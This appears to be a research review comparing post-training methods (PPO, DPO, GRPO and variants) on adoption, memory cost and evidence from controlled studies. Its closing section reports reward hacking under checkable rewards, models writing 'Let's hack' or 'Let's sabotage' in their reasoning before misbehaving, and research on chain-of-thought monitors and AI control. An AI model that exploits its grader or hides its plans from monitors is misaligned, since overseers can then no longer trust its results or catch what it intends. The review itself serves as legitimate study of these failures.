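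| Variant | What it changes | First public | Days until a library had it | Libraries, out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher | Lets good tokens gain more probability before clipping stops the gain | 18 March 2025 | 1 | 7 |
| Dynamic sampling | Skips questions that the model always or never gets right | 18 March 2025 | 17 | 6 |
| Dr. GRPO | Stops dividing by answer length and by the standard deviation | 26 March 2025 | −4 | 6 |
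| GSPO | Computes the probability ratio for a whole answer, not for each token | 24 July 2025 | 3 | 7 |
| Rollout routing replay | Makes the network use the same internal routes in training as it did when writing | 13 October 2025 | 31 | 5 |

Clip-higher is a small edit that raises the upper clipping limit and leaves the lower one unchanged. With the usual upper limit of 0.2, a token with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. Rare but useful continuations therefore gain probability slowly, and the model's answers become more alike.

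Dr. GRPO fixes a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, describes the same problem in training a search agent. If 15 of 16 answers get the same reward and one gets a higher reward, that answer's advantage is 3.75 whether the gap is 1.0 or 0.1, so noise in the grading can count as much as a real solution. Without the division, GRPO's advantage is RLOO's multiplied by a constant, so this well-known correction moved GRPO partway back towards the less famous RLOO.

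GSPO and routing replay address problems in training mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) credits GSPO with stopping the collapse that token-level ratios can cause in these models.

Pan found 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general reinforcement learning method for language models, but only 37 of the methods (2.3%) reached any of the seven libraries. Pan then compared the 31 successful methods from 2025 with 150 others from that year. Small edits to a coefficient, clip, mask or weight made up 29% of the successful group and 9% of the others. More than half of the others added a new training stage or model, so small edits are not typical of variants in general. Papers in the successful group were also more likely to report training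 models of 30 billion parameters or more (41% against 10%).

Libraries added the successful methods very quickly. TRL added GSPO three days after its paper appeared, and four more libraries had it within a week. Nobody could have independently repeated the large training runs behind it in that time, so on the first of the four tests for a fashion, inclusion came before the evidence. The median wait among recent methods that were added was 30 days. By comparison, the rule of thumb Pan cites for scikit-learn, a general machine learning library, is three years since publication and 200 citations.

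Training results don't seem to have decided which methods maintainers accepted. Contributors showed them in 26 of the 88 accepted code proposals (30%) and 9 of the 28 that were not accepted (32%). But adding a method to a library takes little effort and doesn't oblige anyone to use it, and Pan's data doesn't measure how often people do.

### Memory and computing time

Memory use is the most concrete reason to leave PPO. In a common set-up, training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 7 × 16 = 112 GB in training and 7 × 2 = 14 GB when frozen.

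PPO trains the language model (the policy) and the value model, and keeps the reward and reference models frozen. If all four are the same size, they need

$$112 + 112 + 14 + 14 = 252 \text{ GB}.$$

| Method | In training | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reward model, reference model | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reward model, reference model | 140 GB |
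| GRPO with a program as judge | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a program and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 112 GB |

These totals leave out activations (the intermediate results that a network stores while it runs) and any extra memory for generating text. A high-end H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so PPO needs at least four chips and DPO at least two. The number of chips needed can determine whether a university group is able to run the experiment.

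The saving depends heavily on assuming that all the networks are the same size. OpenAI trained its 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a reward model and a value model of 6 billion parameters each. By the same arithmetic, that set-up needs about 3,258 GB, and removing both small models would save 108 GB, or 3%. Memory is therefore a strong reason for small groups to avoid PPO, but a much weaker one for a laboratory that can use a small value model.

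Methods that use the same amount of memory can still differ in training time, because GRPO spends most of its time generating fresh answers. In the reasoning stage of *Rufus-Air*, every two updates used 4,096 fresh answers of up to 30,000 tokens each. The system generated up to four times that many and discarded those from questions that were too easy or too hard.

*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports compute figures for a smaller project that trained only a small set of added weights. DPO ran on a single H100, while GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four H100s, or roughly 160 to 320 GPU-hours.

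Savings in compute can explain why people chose DPO over PPO, and why they preferred GRPO to PPO once they wanted reinforcement learning again. But GRPO takes more compute than DPO, so to switch from DPO they needed a reason to think that generating new answers during training was worth the extra compute. R1's mathematics scores seemed to provide one.

### Ready-made software

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing about how their field changes direction. The interviews ended in May 2023, the month the DPO paper appeared, so they can't be evidence about DPO or GRPO, but they describe a pattern that was familiar before either method existed.

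The interviewed researchers said that a rush of work follows a key paper, applying the new method to one task after another. They called this "following the bandwagon" and "land grab stuff". When the easy results run out, people turn to the method's flaws or look for something new, and eventually another breakthrough restarts the cycle. Most interviewees considered the early work low-status, though some pointed out that it shows where a method works and which obvious ideas fail.

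Good software speeds up the rush to a new method. Gururaja and colleagues describe a "software lottery", in which a method's success depends partly on how easily existing tools can run it. One interviewee said, "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". New students could get started in a few weeks instead of six months. The field also became more concentrated. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, a language model from 2018 that was easy to download and adapt. Only two other papers had ever been cited by more than 20% of the archive's papers in a single year.

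Kang (2024), in *The Structure of Knowledge Diffusion in Sciences and Consequences*, measured part of this effect by matching 19,109 machine learning papers that had public code with 16,833 similar papers that had none. After a paper's first code repository appeared, its monthly citations rose by about 22% relative to the papers without code, with no sign of a rise in the six months before.

The popularity of the underlying software also mattered. In April 2021, 61% of new code used Meta's PyTorch framework and 13% used Google's TensorFlow. Kang's model implies that this gap led to about 7.7% more monthly citations for work using PyTorch.

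These effects are modest and may not carry over to DPO or GRPO. The papers Kang studied date from 2014 to 2021, and the main analysis leaves out the most cited ones, which would include any paper whose method took over a field. Citations also measure attention rather than use. In Pan's comparison, 44% of the papers whose methods reached a library had released training code, the same share as among the other papers. Public code may win a paper more readers, but it doesn't seem to be what gets a method into a library.

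Once a method is in those tools, its default settings shape what people mean by its name. TRL now sets the KL penalty to zero by default, and since August 2025 it has averaged the loss over tokens differently from *DeepSeekMath*.

Errors can spread the same way. Some of Gururaja's interviewees recalled bugs in shared software that invalidated results, including one in a popular evaluation script that greatly inflated scores on a well-cited dataset.

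### Secrecy, benchmarks and reviewers

Secrecy at the leading labs made R1 more influential than it might otherwise have been. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and credited large-scale reinforcement learning, but didn't publish the algorithm. Four months later R1 reached similar scores, and DeepSeek released its weights along with a paper that identified GRPO as the training algorithm. Researchers who wanted to reproduce o1 now had a worked example, and for a while it was the obvious one to copy, which resembles the start of an informational cascade.

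Large developers still disclose little about their methods. Pan read 13 technical reports on open models of at least 100 billion parameters and looked for the 13 variants that the libraries had most widely adopted. Only six mention using any of them under its usual name. OpenAI's report on its open model, gpt-oss, gives no details. Outsiders therefore know little about what the best-funded groups use, and the few teams that do publish strongly influence everyone else.

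Benchmarks probably also encouraged the use of checkable rewards. Gururaja's interviewees complained that a better benchmark score was the only result they didn't have to defend further to reviewers. With RLVR, the program that supplies the reward is often much the same as the program that marks the test, so training directly optimises the score reported in the results table.

That number can be noisy. AIME, the mathematics competition that many of these papers use as a benchmark, has 30 problems a year. When Chang and colleagues tested the same model twice on the 2025 problems, the scores differed by 4.6 points. A researcher who tries several small edits to GRPO on a test like that will eventually find one that seems to help.

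The role of reviewers is harder to establish. One interviewee told Gururaja and colleagues that anyone who tries to break with the current paradigm gets bad reviews. Far more interviewees blamed the field's rapid growth, which has left much of the reviewing to junior researchers who know mainly the current methods. Both complaints are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers treated papers on PPO, DPO or GRPO differently.

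### What publication counts show

Most publication counts are too coarse to show how large these shifts were. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Papers on language models surged from fewer than 340 a year through 2022 to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on reinforcement learning grew smoothly, from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025. The conferences grew almost as fast, so reinforcement learning's share of accepted papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%.

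This smooth curve covers reinforcement learning as a whole, so it can't show one method replacing another within the topic. Khanbayov and Kurban remark that such substitution did take place, but they don't break it down by training method. Their labels also come from titles and authors' keywords, so a DPO paper might be labelled "preference optimisation" and a GRPO paper "reinforcement learning". A switch from DPO to GRPO would then look like growth in reinforcement learning.

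*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers 77 conferences and finds that papers on language models rose from 503 in 2019 to 7,109 in 2024. It sorts the papers into broad themes such as efficient adaptation and reasoning, so its data can't separate papers on DPO from papers on PPO either.

The most useful test would be a count of DPO and GRPO papers at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference whose submissions closed eight months after R1. No first-hand count appears to exist. AI-RADAR's *Trends from the ICLR 2026 conference* reports that GRPO seems to have overtaken DPO there, but gives no numbers and no method. Other summaries stop at the level of the topic:

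- ICLR (2026) reports 5,355 accepted papers out of 19,525 submissions, without a breakdown by training method.
- PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* puts 920 of 5,410 posters (17%) under reinforcement learning or RLHF.
- Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists the most common keywords. Reinforcement learning appears twice because of a difference in capital letters, and neither DPO nor GRPO is on the list.

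Somebody could do the count fairly easily, since a public dataset on Hugging Face, *iclr 2026*, includes the abstracts. They would have to separate papers that study GRPO from those that only use it to train something or mention it as a baseline.

Pan's data come closest to a count of methods, though they cover only reinforcement learning and start in 2025. The number of papers proposing a general method rose from 72 in the first quarter of 2025 to 386 in the first quarter of 2026. But in each of those five quarters, only five to seven of the new methods were added to one of the standard libraries within 180 days.

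It's also unclear how many of the proposals address problems that users have. Of the methods Pan counted, 218 try to handle rewards that are too rare to learn from. Pan searched 7,075 discussion threads in the seven libraries and found 48 with reports of a training failure, but none was about rare rewards. This is only weak evidence of a mismatch, because users may describe the problem in other words or never report it.

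### Has GRPO replaced RLHF?

*Rufus-Air*, published in September 2026, is a good check on the idea that each new method replaces the last. Chang and colleagues trained an open base model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages: supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of agent work, and finally RLHF.

They added the reward-model stage for two reasons. The model's answers had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming much more useful, and none of those stages had explicitly checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content. No program can reliably judge either quality, so they used an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. They ran this stage last because a learned reward is easy to exploit, and running it late gives the model less time to do so.

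This final stage uses GRPO, so "from RLHF to GRPO" is a misleading description. GRPO replaced PPO, but the learned reward model remained. Chang and colleagues use "RLHF" for any reinforcement learning against such a model, and they collected no new human labels. The stage raised the model's win rate on a set of creative writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%, while the other scores they tracked during the run changed by at most 1.3 points.

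Chang and colleagues decided against DPO because they wanted to reward the model's own newly generated answers instead of training on a fixed set of pairs. DPO is no longer the main method in open recipes, but other teams still use it as a middle step that takes little compute. Olmo 3, an open model from December 2025, went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR in that order, and Verma describes a web agent trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GSPO.

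GRPO's role is already changing. Lambert and Timbers trace multi-teacher distillation to MiMo Flash v2, a model from January 2026, and report that DeepSeek had adopted it by April and NVIDIA by June. In these recipes, reinforcement learning no longer produces the final model directly. However, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, also from June 2026, stays closer to the R1 recipe.

In *Rufus-Air*, the choice of algorithm seems to have mattered less than the attention it gets would suggest. Chang and colleagues call their use of GSPO for reasoning "a practical rather than algorithmic choice" and credit the gains in the reasoning stage mainly to careful filtering of the training problems. They caution, though, that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than full experiments.

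## Do the newer methods beat the ones they displaced?

Controlled comparisons support one recent change well. Training a model on its own fresh answers, with a reward that a program can check, helps with mathematics and similar problems. The evidence for most of the new loss functions is much weaker, and their advantages tend to shrink when someone other than the inventor tests them.

### PPO against DPO

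DPO caught on in autumn 2023, but the first careful comparisons with PPO didn't come out until the following spring, so the switch fails the first of the four tests for a fashion. The early evidence favored PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) noted that methods like DPO topped the academic benchmarks while ChatGPT and Claude relied on reward models and PPO-style training. In their own experiments, PPO outperformed DPO every time.

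*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with each method on five preference datasets and scored the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher with all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It was better at coding (+2.9) and reasoning (+1.3) but worse on truthfulness (−2.5).

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Across 14 datasets, all used with DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. UltraFeedback, which scored highest, rates each answer both overall and on separate qualities. Using the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall rating raised the score by 0.7 points, as much as switching from DPO to PPO.

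PPO's average lead over DPO on safety was 2.3 points, and all of it came from one dataset. Training on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote between two chatbots' answers, cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. On the other four datasets, PPO averaged 0.2 points behind. The overall lead therefore mainly shows that PPO picked up less from one bad dataset, not that it is the safer algorithm.

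A larger study then ranked PPO well behind other algorithms. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs on a 2-billion-parameter model, trying three values for each of three settings per algorithm. A larger model judged each trained model's answers to 200 prompts against the starting model's.

| Method | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpful and harmless dialogue |
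|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| DPO (with fresh data) | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |

With 200 prompts, the difference between two of these win rates has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. GRPO's six-point lead over DPO on summaries is therefore weak evidence that it is the better method. PPO's deficit is larger, but Spangher and colleagues tuned only its learning rate, KL penalty and sampling temperature, not the settings for its value model. Their version of DPO also collected new preferences during training, whereas the version people adopted in 2023 used a fixed dataset. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, did about as well as either of the newer methods.

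These studies don't settle whether DPO or PPO is better in general. A small group still had good reason to choose DPO, since halving memory use is worth losing a point or so of accuracy.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested whether the many revisions of DPO had improved it, a question that dozens of papers had left open. Each paper that proposes a method tends to use its own base model, data and benchmarks, so Li wrote a single framework in which the methods differ only in their loss function. The study took about 240 training runs on Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models and cost only about $705 in computing time.

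Li trained the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and tested them on 1,319 held-out problems. At 1.5 billion parameters (1.5B), Li ran plain DPO and 19 alternatives with five seeds each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO did best with 53.9%, and SimPO came last with 38.2%. None of the 19 was significantly better than plain DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

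A second experiment compared fewer methods at four model sizes. SGRPO is Li's name for a token-level version of GRPO. The last column uses a more lenient way of reading the answers.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | – |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
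| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – | – |

SimPO was the worst of these methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7B. SFT was the best fixed-data method at 1.5B but produced almost no improvement at 7B. A group that chose its method from results on a small model would have chosen badly for the larger one.

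The differences also nearly disappeared on other tests. At 1.5B parameters, the five methods' scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder benchmark, where all scored about 27%. On average across three tests of general reasoning, every trained model scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. But these models weren't trained on MATH problems, so the result shows only that the gains didn't transfer. The methods might still differ if researchers trained the models on harder mathematics.

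### Why ORPO's lead didn't count

ORPO averaged 4.12 points more than plain DPO, with a p-value of 0.013. If the two methods were really equal, a gap that large would appear in about 1.3% of such experiments. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05, but Li ran 19 tests. If all 19 alternatives were exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

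$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 0.62.$$

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/19 ≈ 0.0026. ORPO's p-value of 0.013 is well above that. It would also miss the threshold under a milder correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant.

ORPO and DPO may still differ in performance even though ORPO failed the test. The averages and spreads that Li reports give an ordinary 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points for ORPO's advantage. Widening the interval to match the corrected threshold gives about −2 to +10 points, so ORPO could be slightly worse than DPO or much better.

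Li's experiment is good evidence that no alternative beats DPO by a wide and reliable margin in this setting, but five seeds per method are too few to rule out gains of a few points. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but this can't be right, because ORPO's difference of 2.48 standard deviations was not statistically significant. By the usual formula, detecting a difference of 0.8 would take about 26 seeds per method for a single test and nearly 50 with the correction for multiple comparisons.

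### Problems with Li's comparison

Much of SimPO's rise from worst to best comes from how the models format their answers. Li's main score counts an answer only if the model writes it in the expected form. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under this rule, but 62.9% under a lenient rule that looks for the number elsewhere in the reply. Under the lenient rule, training with SFT, DPO or SimPO made the 3B model 19 to 22 points worse. At 7B, DPO ranks first under the lenient rule and SimPO ranks fourth of five. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to the reversal, but still recommends SimPO at that size.

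SimPO's poor result at 1.5B may come from its settings. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token in the two answers, multiplies the difference by a number $\beta$, and aims for a margin $\gamma$. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so the difference has to reach $\gamma/\beta = 5$. A typical token in the preferred answer would then have to be $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely as one in the rejected answer. SimPO's inventors used a $\beta$ of 2.0 or 2.5. With $\beta = 2$ and the same margin, the token would have to be only about 1.3 times as likely. Li says the variants ran with their published defaults, but this doesn't seem to be true of SimPO, and 0.1 is a common value of $\beta$ for DPO.

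A bug also made the component that shuffles the training data ignore the random seeds, so supposedly separate runs were identical. Li found and fixed the bug, then retrained five methods at 1.5B. SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%, and DPO's from 51.2% to 49.1%. KTO's three new runs ranged from 48.9% to 53.2%, a wider range than the gap between KTO and DPO. Li didn't repeat the 7B runs, so each score at that size effectively comes from one run. In the 20-way comparison, 12 methods ended training with identical losses for all five seeds, but Li reports some spread in accuracy for every method, so it isn't clear what variation the significance tests were measuring.

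Li also tested only one model family, and all the preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K, although people mostly use DPO and its variants to teach chat preferences. Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest. Using LoRA instead of training all the weights made little difference at 3B, but Li didn't make that comparison at 7B. Li didn't measure safety either, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two methods that tie on arithmetic could still differ there.

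Li ranks the factors by their effect on scores, with model size accounting for about 50 points, the broad type of training about 10, the use of fresh answers instead of fixed data about 9, and the loss function about 1. The estimate for the loss function is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. At 1.5B parameters, SGRPO scored 58.0%, while GSPO, which is in all seven of the libraries Pan examined, scored 39.6% at an earlier checkpoint. CISPO, another relative of GRPO, collapsed to 5.2%. GSPO and CISPO may have needed different settings, as may any other method that Li ran with only one configuration.

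### Refinements of GRPO

*DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger test of a different kind of refinement. The researchers kept GRPO fixed and changed which answers it learned from, how heavily it weighted them, or how it mixed subjects. One change was a stricter version of dynamic sampling, which filters out questions that are too easy or too hard. They trained a 7B Qwen base model in 13 configurations, using the same 12 seeds for each, and tested the results on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, logic and science.

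Plain GRPO, which treats all the data alike, raised the average score by 7.76 points (95% confidence interval 7.28 to 8.25), and no policy clearly improved on that. The strict filter changed the score by +0.08 points (−0.67 to +0.82). This null result is far more informative than ORPO's because it makes a gain of even one point unlikely. The effect of putting more weight on answers with large advantages is less certain, with an interval from −3.28 to +1.57. Liang and colleagues note that they haven't shown the policies to be equivalent, and that some might do better with longer training or other settings.

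The extra seeds changed the ranking. Keeping only the half of the answers with the largest advantages was the best selection method after three seeds but fell below plain GRPO after twelve. Rankings also depended on the choice of benchmarks. Liang and colleagues ranked nine configurations of a related model on a mostly mathematical set of tests and again on the full set, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, mainly because the smaller set left out logic.

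Seeds matter less in some studies. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), runs of a 32B coding model with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.5 points or less. But in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of a 35B model scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That gap was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. It was partly another formatting problem, because the low-scoring run failed to produce the requested answer line 41% of the time. Testing also adds noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points from rerunning the same test on the same model with different seeds.

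Some recent methods beat GRPO over several seeds. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), VEPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points in all three paired runs at each of two model sizes. In *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026), all five CompPO runs beat every GRPO run, averaging 61.7% against GRPO's 56.2%. These tests are better than most new methods get, but the methods' inventors ran both. The CompPO comparison also gave GRPO only 16 answers per update, so its result may not hold in larger runs. VEPO's lead over another recent method, AEPO, was only 0.4 points on a related measure, and the interval included zero.

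Multiple comparisons are a problem for the whole field, too. If none of the methods in the 1,598 papers Pan counted worked, and each team ran one honest test at the usual threshold, about 40 teams would still find a statistically significant improvement by luck.

### Earlier reality checks

Other areas of machine learning have had the same problem. Researchers proposed a long series of new loss functions for generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older way of generating images. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues gave the competing versions equal tuning budgets and found that most could reach similar scores. Li compares the DPO variants with this case.

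Metric learning trains a network to judge how similar two images are. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim used the same network and proper tuning to retest loss functions that earlier papers had presented as large improvements. They found that these functions were only slightly better than much older ones.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average results looked as if they came from different algorithms. Li also used five seeds for each DPO variant.

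Model size makes comparison even harder in post-training. Laboratories train models far larger than Li's, and if Li is even partly right that rankings change between 1.5B and 7B parameters, they can't rely on small-model comparisons to choose a method. Such comparisons can still show that a claimed improvement is fragile.

### Fresh answers and checkable rewards

The gains from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards are larger and have held up better. When Liang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a Llama model, plain GRPO raised its average score by 10.25 points (95% interval 7.75 to 12.33). In Li's study, SGRPO beat SFT by 3.6 points and DPO by 8.9 at 1.5B parameters. At 0.5B, it used 46 times as much compute and did slightly worse than both, probably because a model that small finds too few correct answers to learn from.

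These results don't show which part of the method produced them. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method that uses the same checking program. In the simpler method, the model writes many answers and is then fine-tuned on the correct ones. Chaudhry registered the main hypotheses before training, used three seeds, and tried 27 combinations of settings and training data for the simpler method but only one recipe for GRPO.

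On computer-generated counting problems, GRPO beat the simpler method by 10.9 points in the main comparison, and by 8.4 and 9.2 points in two others where both methods sampled the same number of answers. Chaudhry then ran the simpler method in three rounds, drawing new answers from the current model each time, and this recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. Fresh answers therefore explain at least part of GRPO's advantage. The rest could come from learning from wrong answers as well as right ones, or from refreshing the answers 300 times instead of three.

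GRPO mostly made the model more reliable. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model already solved 98 of 100 sampled problems, slightly more than the trained models did. But on the hardest third of the test, single-attempt accuracy rose from 29% to as much as 58%. Chaudhry used one small Qwen model and one artificial task, so the exact figures may not hold for other models or tasks.

Fresh answers also seem to help with chat, where no program can check the result. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained Llama and Qwen models on their own new answers, scored by a learned reward model. With GRPO, the average on three chat benchmarks rose from 7.1 to 32.1 for one Llama model and from 12.0 to 31.0 for the corresponding Qwen model. PPO and a version of DPO with fresh answers also worked, though GRPO did best. Models that other teams had trained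 mainly on mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing, so the case for checkable rewards doesn't extend much beyond problems with checkable answers.

### Random rewards and the Qwen models

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cast doubt on many of the reported gains in reasoning. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards often produced no gain in Llama models or in OLMo, the Allen Institute's open models.

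Random rewards should raise every token's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues traced the gain to GRPO's clipping, which upsets this balance. Clipping soon stops training from raising a rare token's probability, while a token already at 90% never reaches its upper limit. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code that it doesn't run, and this habit grew from 65% of answers to more than 90%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are.

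Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and attributed it to memorised test questions. When they gave Qwen the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems from a newer benchmark, Qwen's rate was zero. When they trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic, correct rewards produced steady gains and random rewards didn't. A single run on Chaudhry's new counting problems gave a similar result, with random rewards lowering accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7%.

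Memorisation and clipping could both contribute, since clipping might strengthen a habit of recalling answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that the newer Qwen3-8B also gains from incorrect rewards, while comparable Llama and OLMo models don't. Li's models all came from the Qwen 2.5 family, and the MATH benchmark Li used includes the MATH-500 problems.

Some of the reported gains came from measuring the original model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including *Spurious Rewards*, against official and standardised test scores. Most had understated how well the model did before training, for example by using a poor prompt format or misreading its answers. In several of the papers, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when the original was tested properly.

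## How does a new training method change what safety researchers study?

A new training method can redirect safety research even if it is no better than the old one, because it changes which experiments outsiders have the resources to run and which failures they can see. Once laboratories deploy models trained with the method, questions about those models become more urgent, and funders and reviewers may favour work that addresses them. Most of the evidence for these effects comes from researchers' own accounts, though counts of conference papers provide a partial check.

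### How methods shape research questions

The easiest influence to trace is how much work a method takes to study. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Geodesic Research, is a clear example, although it concerns pretraining. The researchers added more text about well-behaved AI systems to a model's training data, which cut its rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and the effect persisted through post-training. They credit open-source tools with making this kind of research much easier. With those tools, they didn't have to write their own software for training across many machines or collect a whole pretraining dataset.

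Researchers also find it easier to justify work on a failure that people have already seen. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, made this point in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), a defence of such research published two months after ChatGPT's launch. He argued that most audiences won't care about a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody has built an RLHF system or observed the flaw.

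*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) links the deployment of chat models to the growth of research on red-teaming (attacking a model to find harmful behaviour), alignment training and safeguards. Unlike a base model, a chatbot has rules, and once it is public, thousands of people can try to make it break them and anyone can observe the failures.

The influence of funders is harder to document. One commenter on *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a critical history of alignment research, describes how junior researchers took up AI control after Redwood Research, a non-profit, promoted it. AI control aims to get useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its developers. The commenter says small grants and short training programmes pushed these researchers to start experiments within days, when they might have done better to read and think for six weeks. Another commenter,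 Jan Kulveit, recalls that his group in Prague chose in 2023 not to pursue ideas that would make models more capable, and then had trouble raising money and keeping staff. Neither anecdote shows that a change of training method affected any grants.

Evidence about reviewers is also indirect. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics and about 1% on studies of people. That may be because reviewers prefer benchmark scores, as some of the researchers Gururaja interviewed complained, but benchmarks are also much cheaper than studies of people.

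### What RLHF, DPO and RLVR led researchers to ask

PPO-based RLHF needed paid labellers and several large networks, so few groups outside companies could run all of it. Researchers mostly asked about its parts. They wanted to know whose preferences the data recorded, what to do when labellers disagreed, which bad answers a reward model would score highly, and how hard they could train against that model before quality fell. A more basic problem was how to supervise AI systems on tasks where people can't judge the answers, and the search for ways to do this is called scalable oversight.

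DPO let university groups with only one or two chips fine-tune a model on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, then test what it refused. Researchers paid more attention to the data because a bad set of preferences could make a model much less safe, as Ivison and colleagues found with votes from Chatbot Arena. But some questions can't be studied with DPO, because there is no separate reward model to inspect and the model generates no text during training, so researchers can't watch reward hacking develop.

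RLVR renewed interest in reward hacking, because a model can earn reward by exploiting a mistake in the program that checks its answers. The model also writes out long reasoning before it answers, and sometimes describes the exploit there. Because DeepSeek released R1's weights, outsiders could study both the reward hacking and the reasoning without paying for a large training run.

### Readable reasoning as a research agenda

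In July 2025, six months after R1, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations proposed an agenda built around this reasoning. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), recommends research on monitors, automated systems that read a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and flag signs that it intends to misbehave.

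Korbak and colleagues' argument depends on how developers train reasoning models. Earlier models also reasoned in writing when asked, but training pushed that text to look helpful and harmless, just like any other output. Reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't directly reward or punish the reasoning, so the reasoning may reveal plans that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues cite cases in which models wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so.

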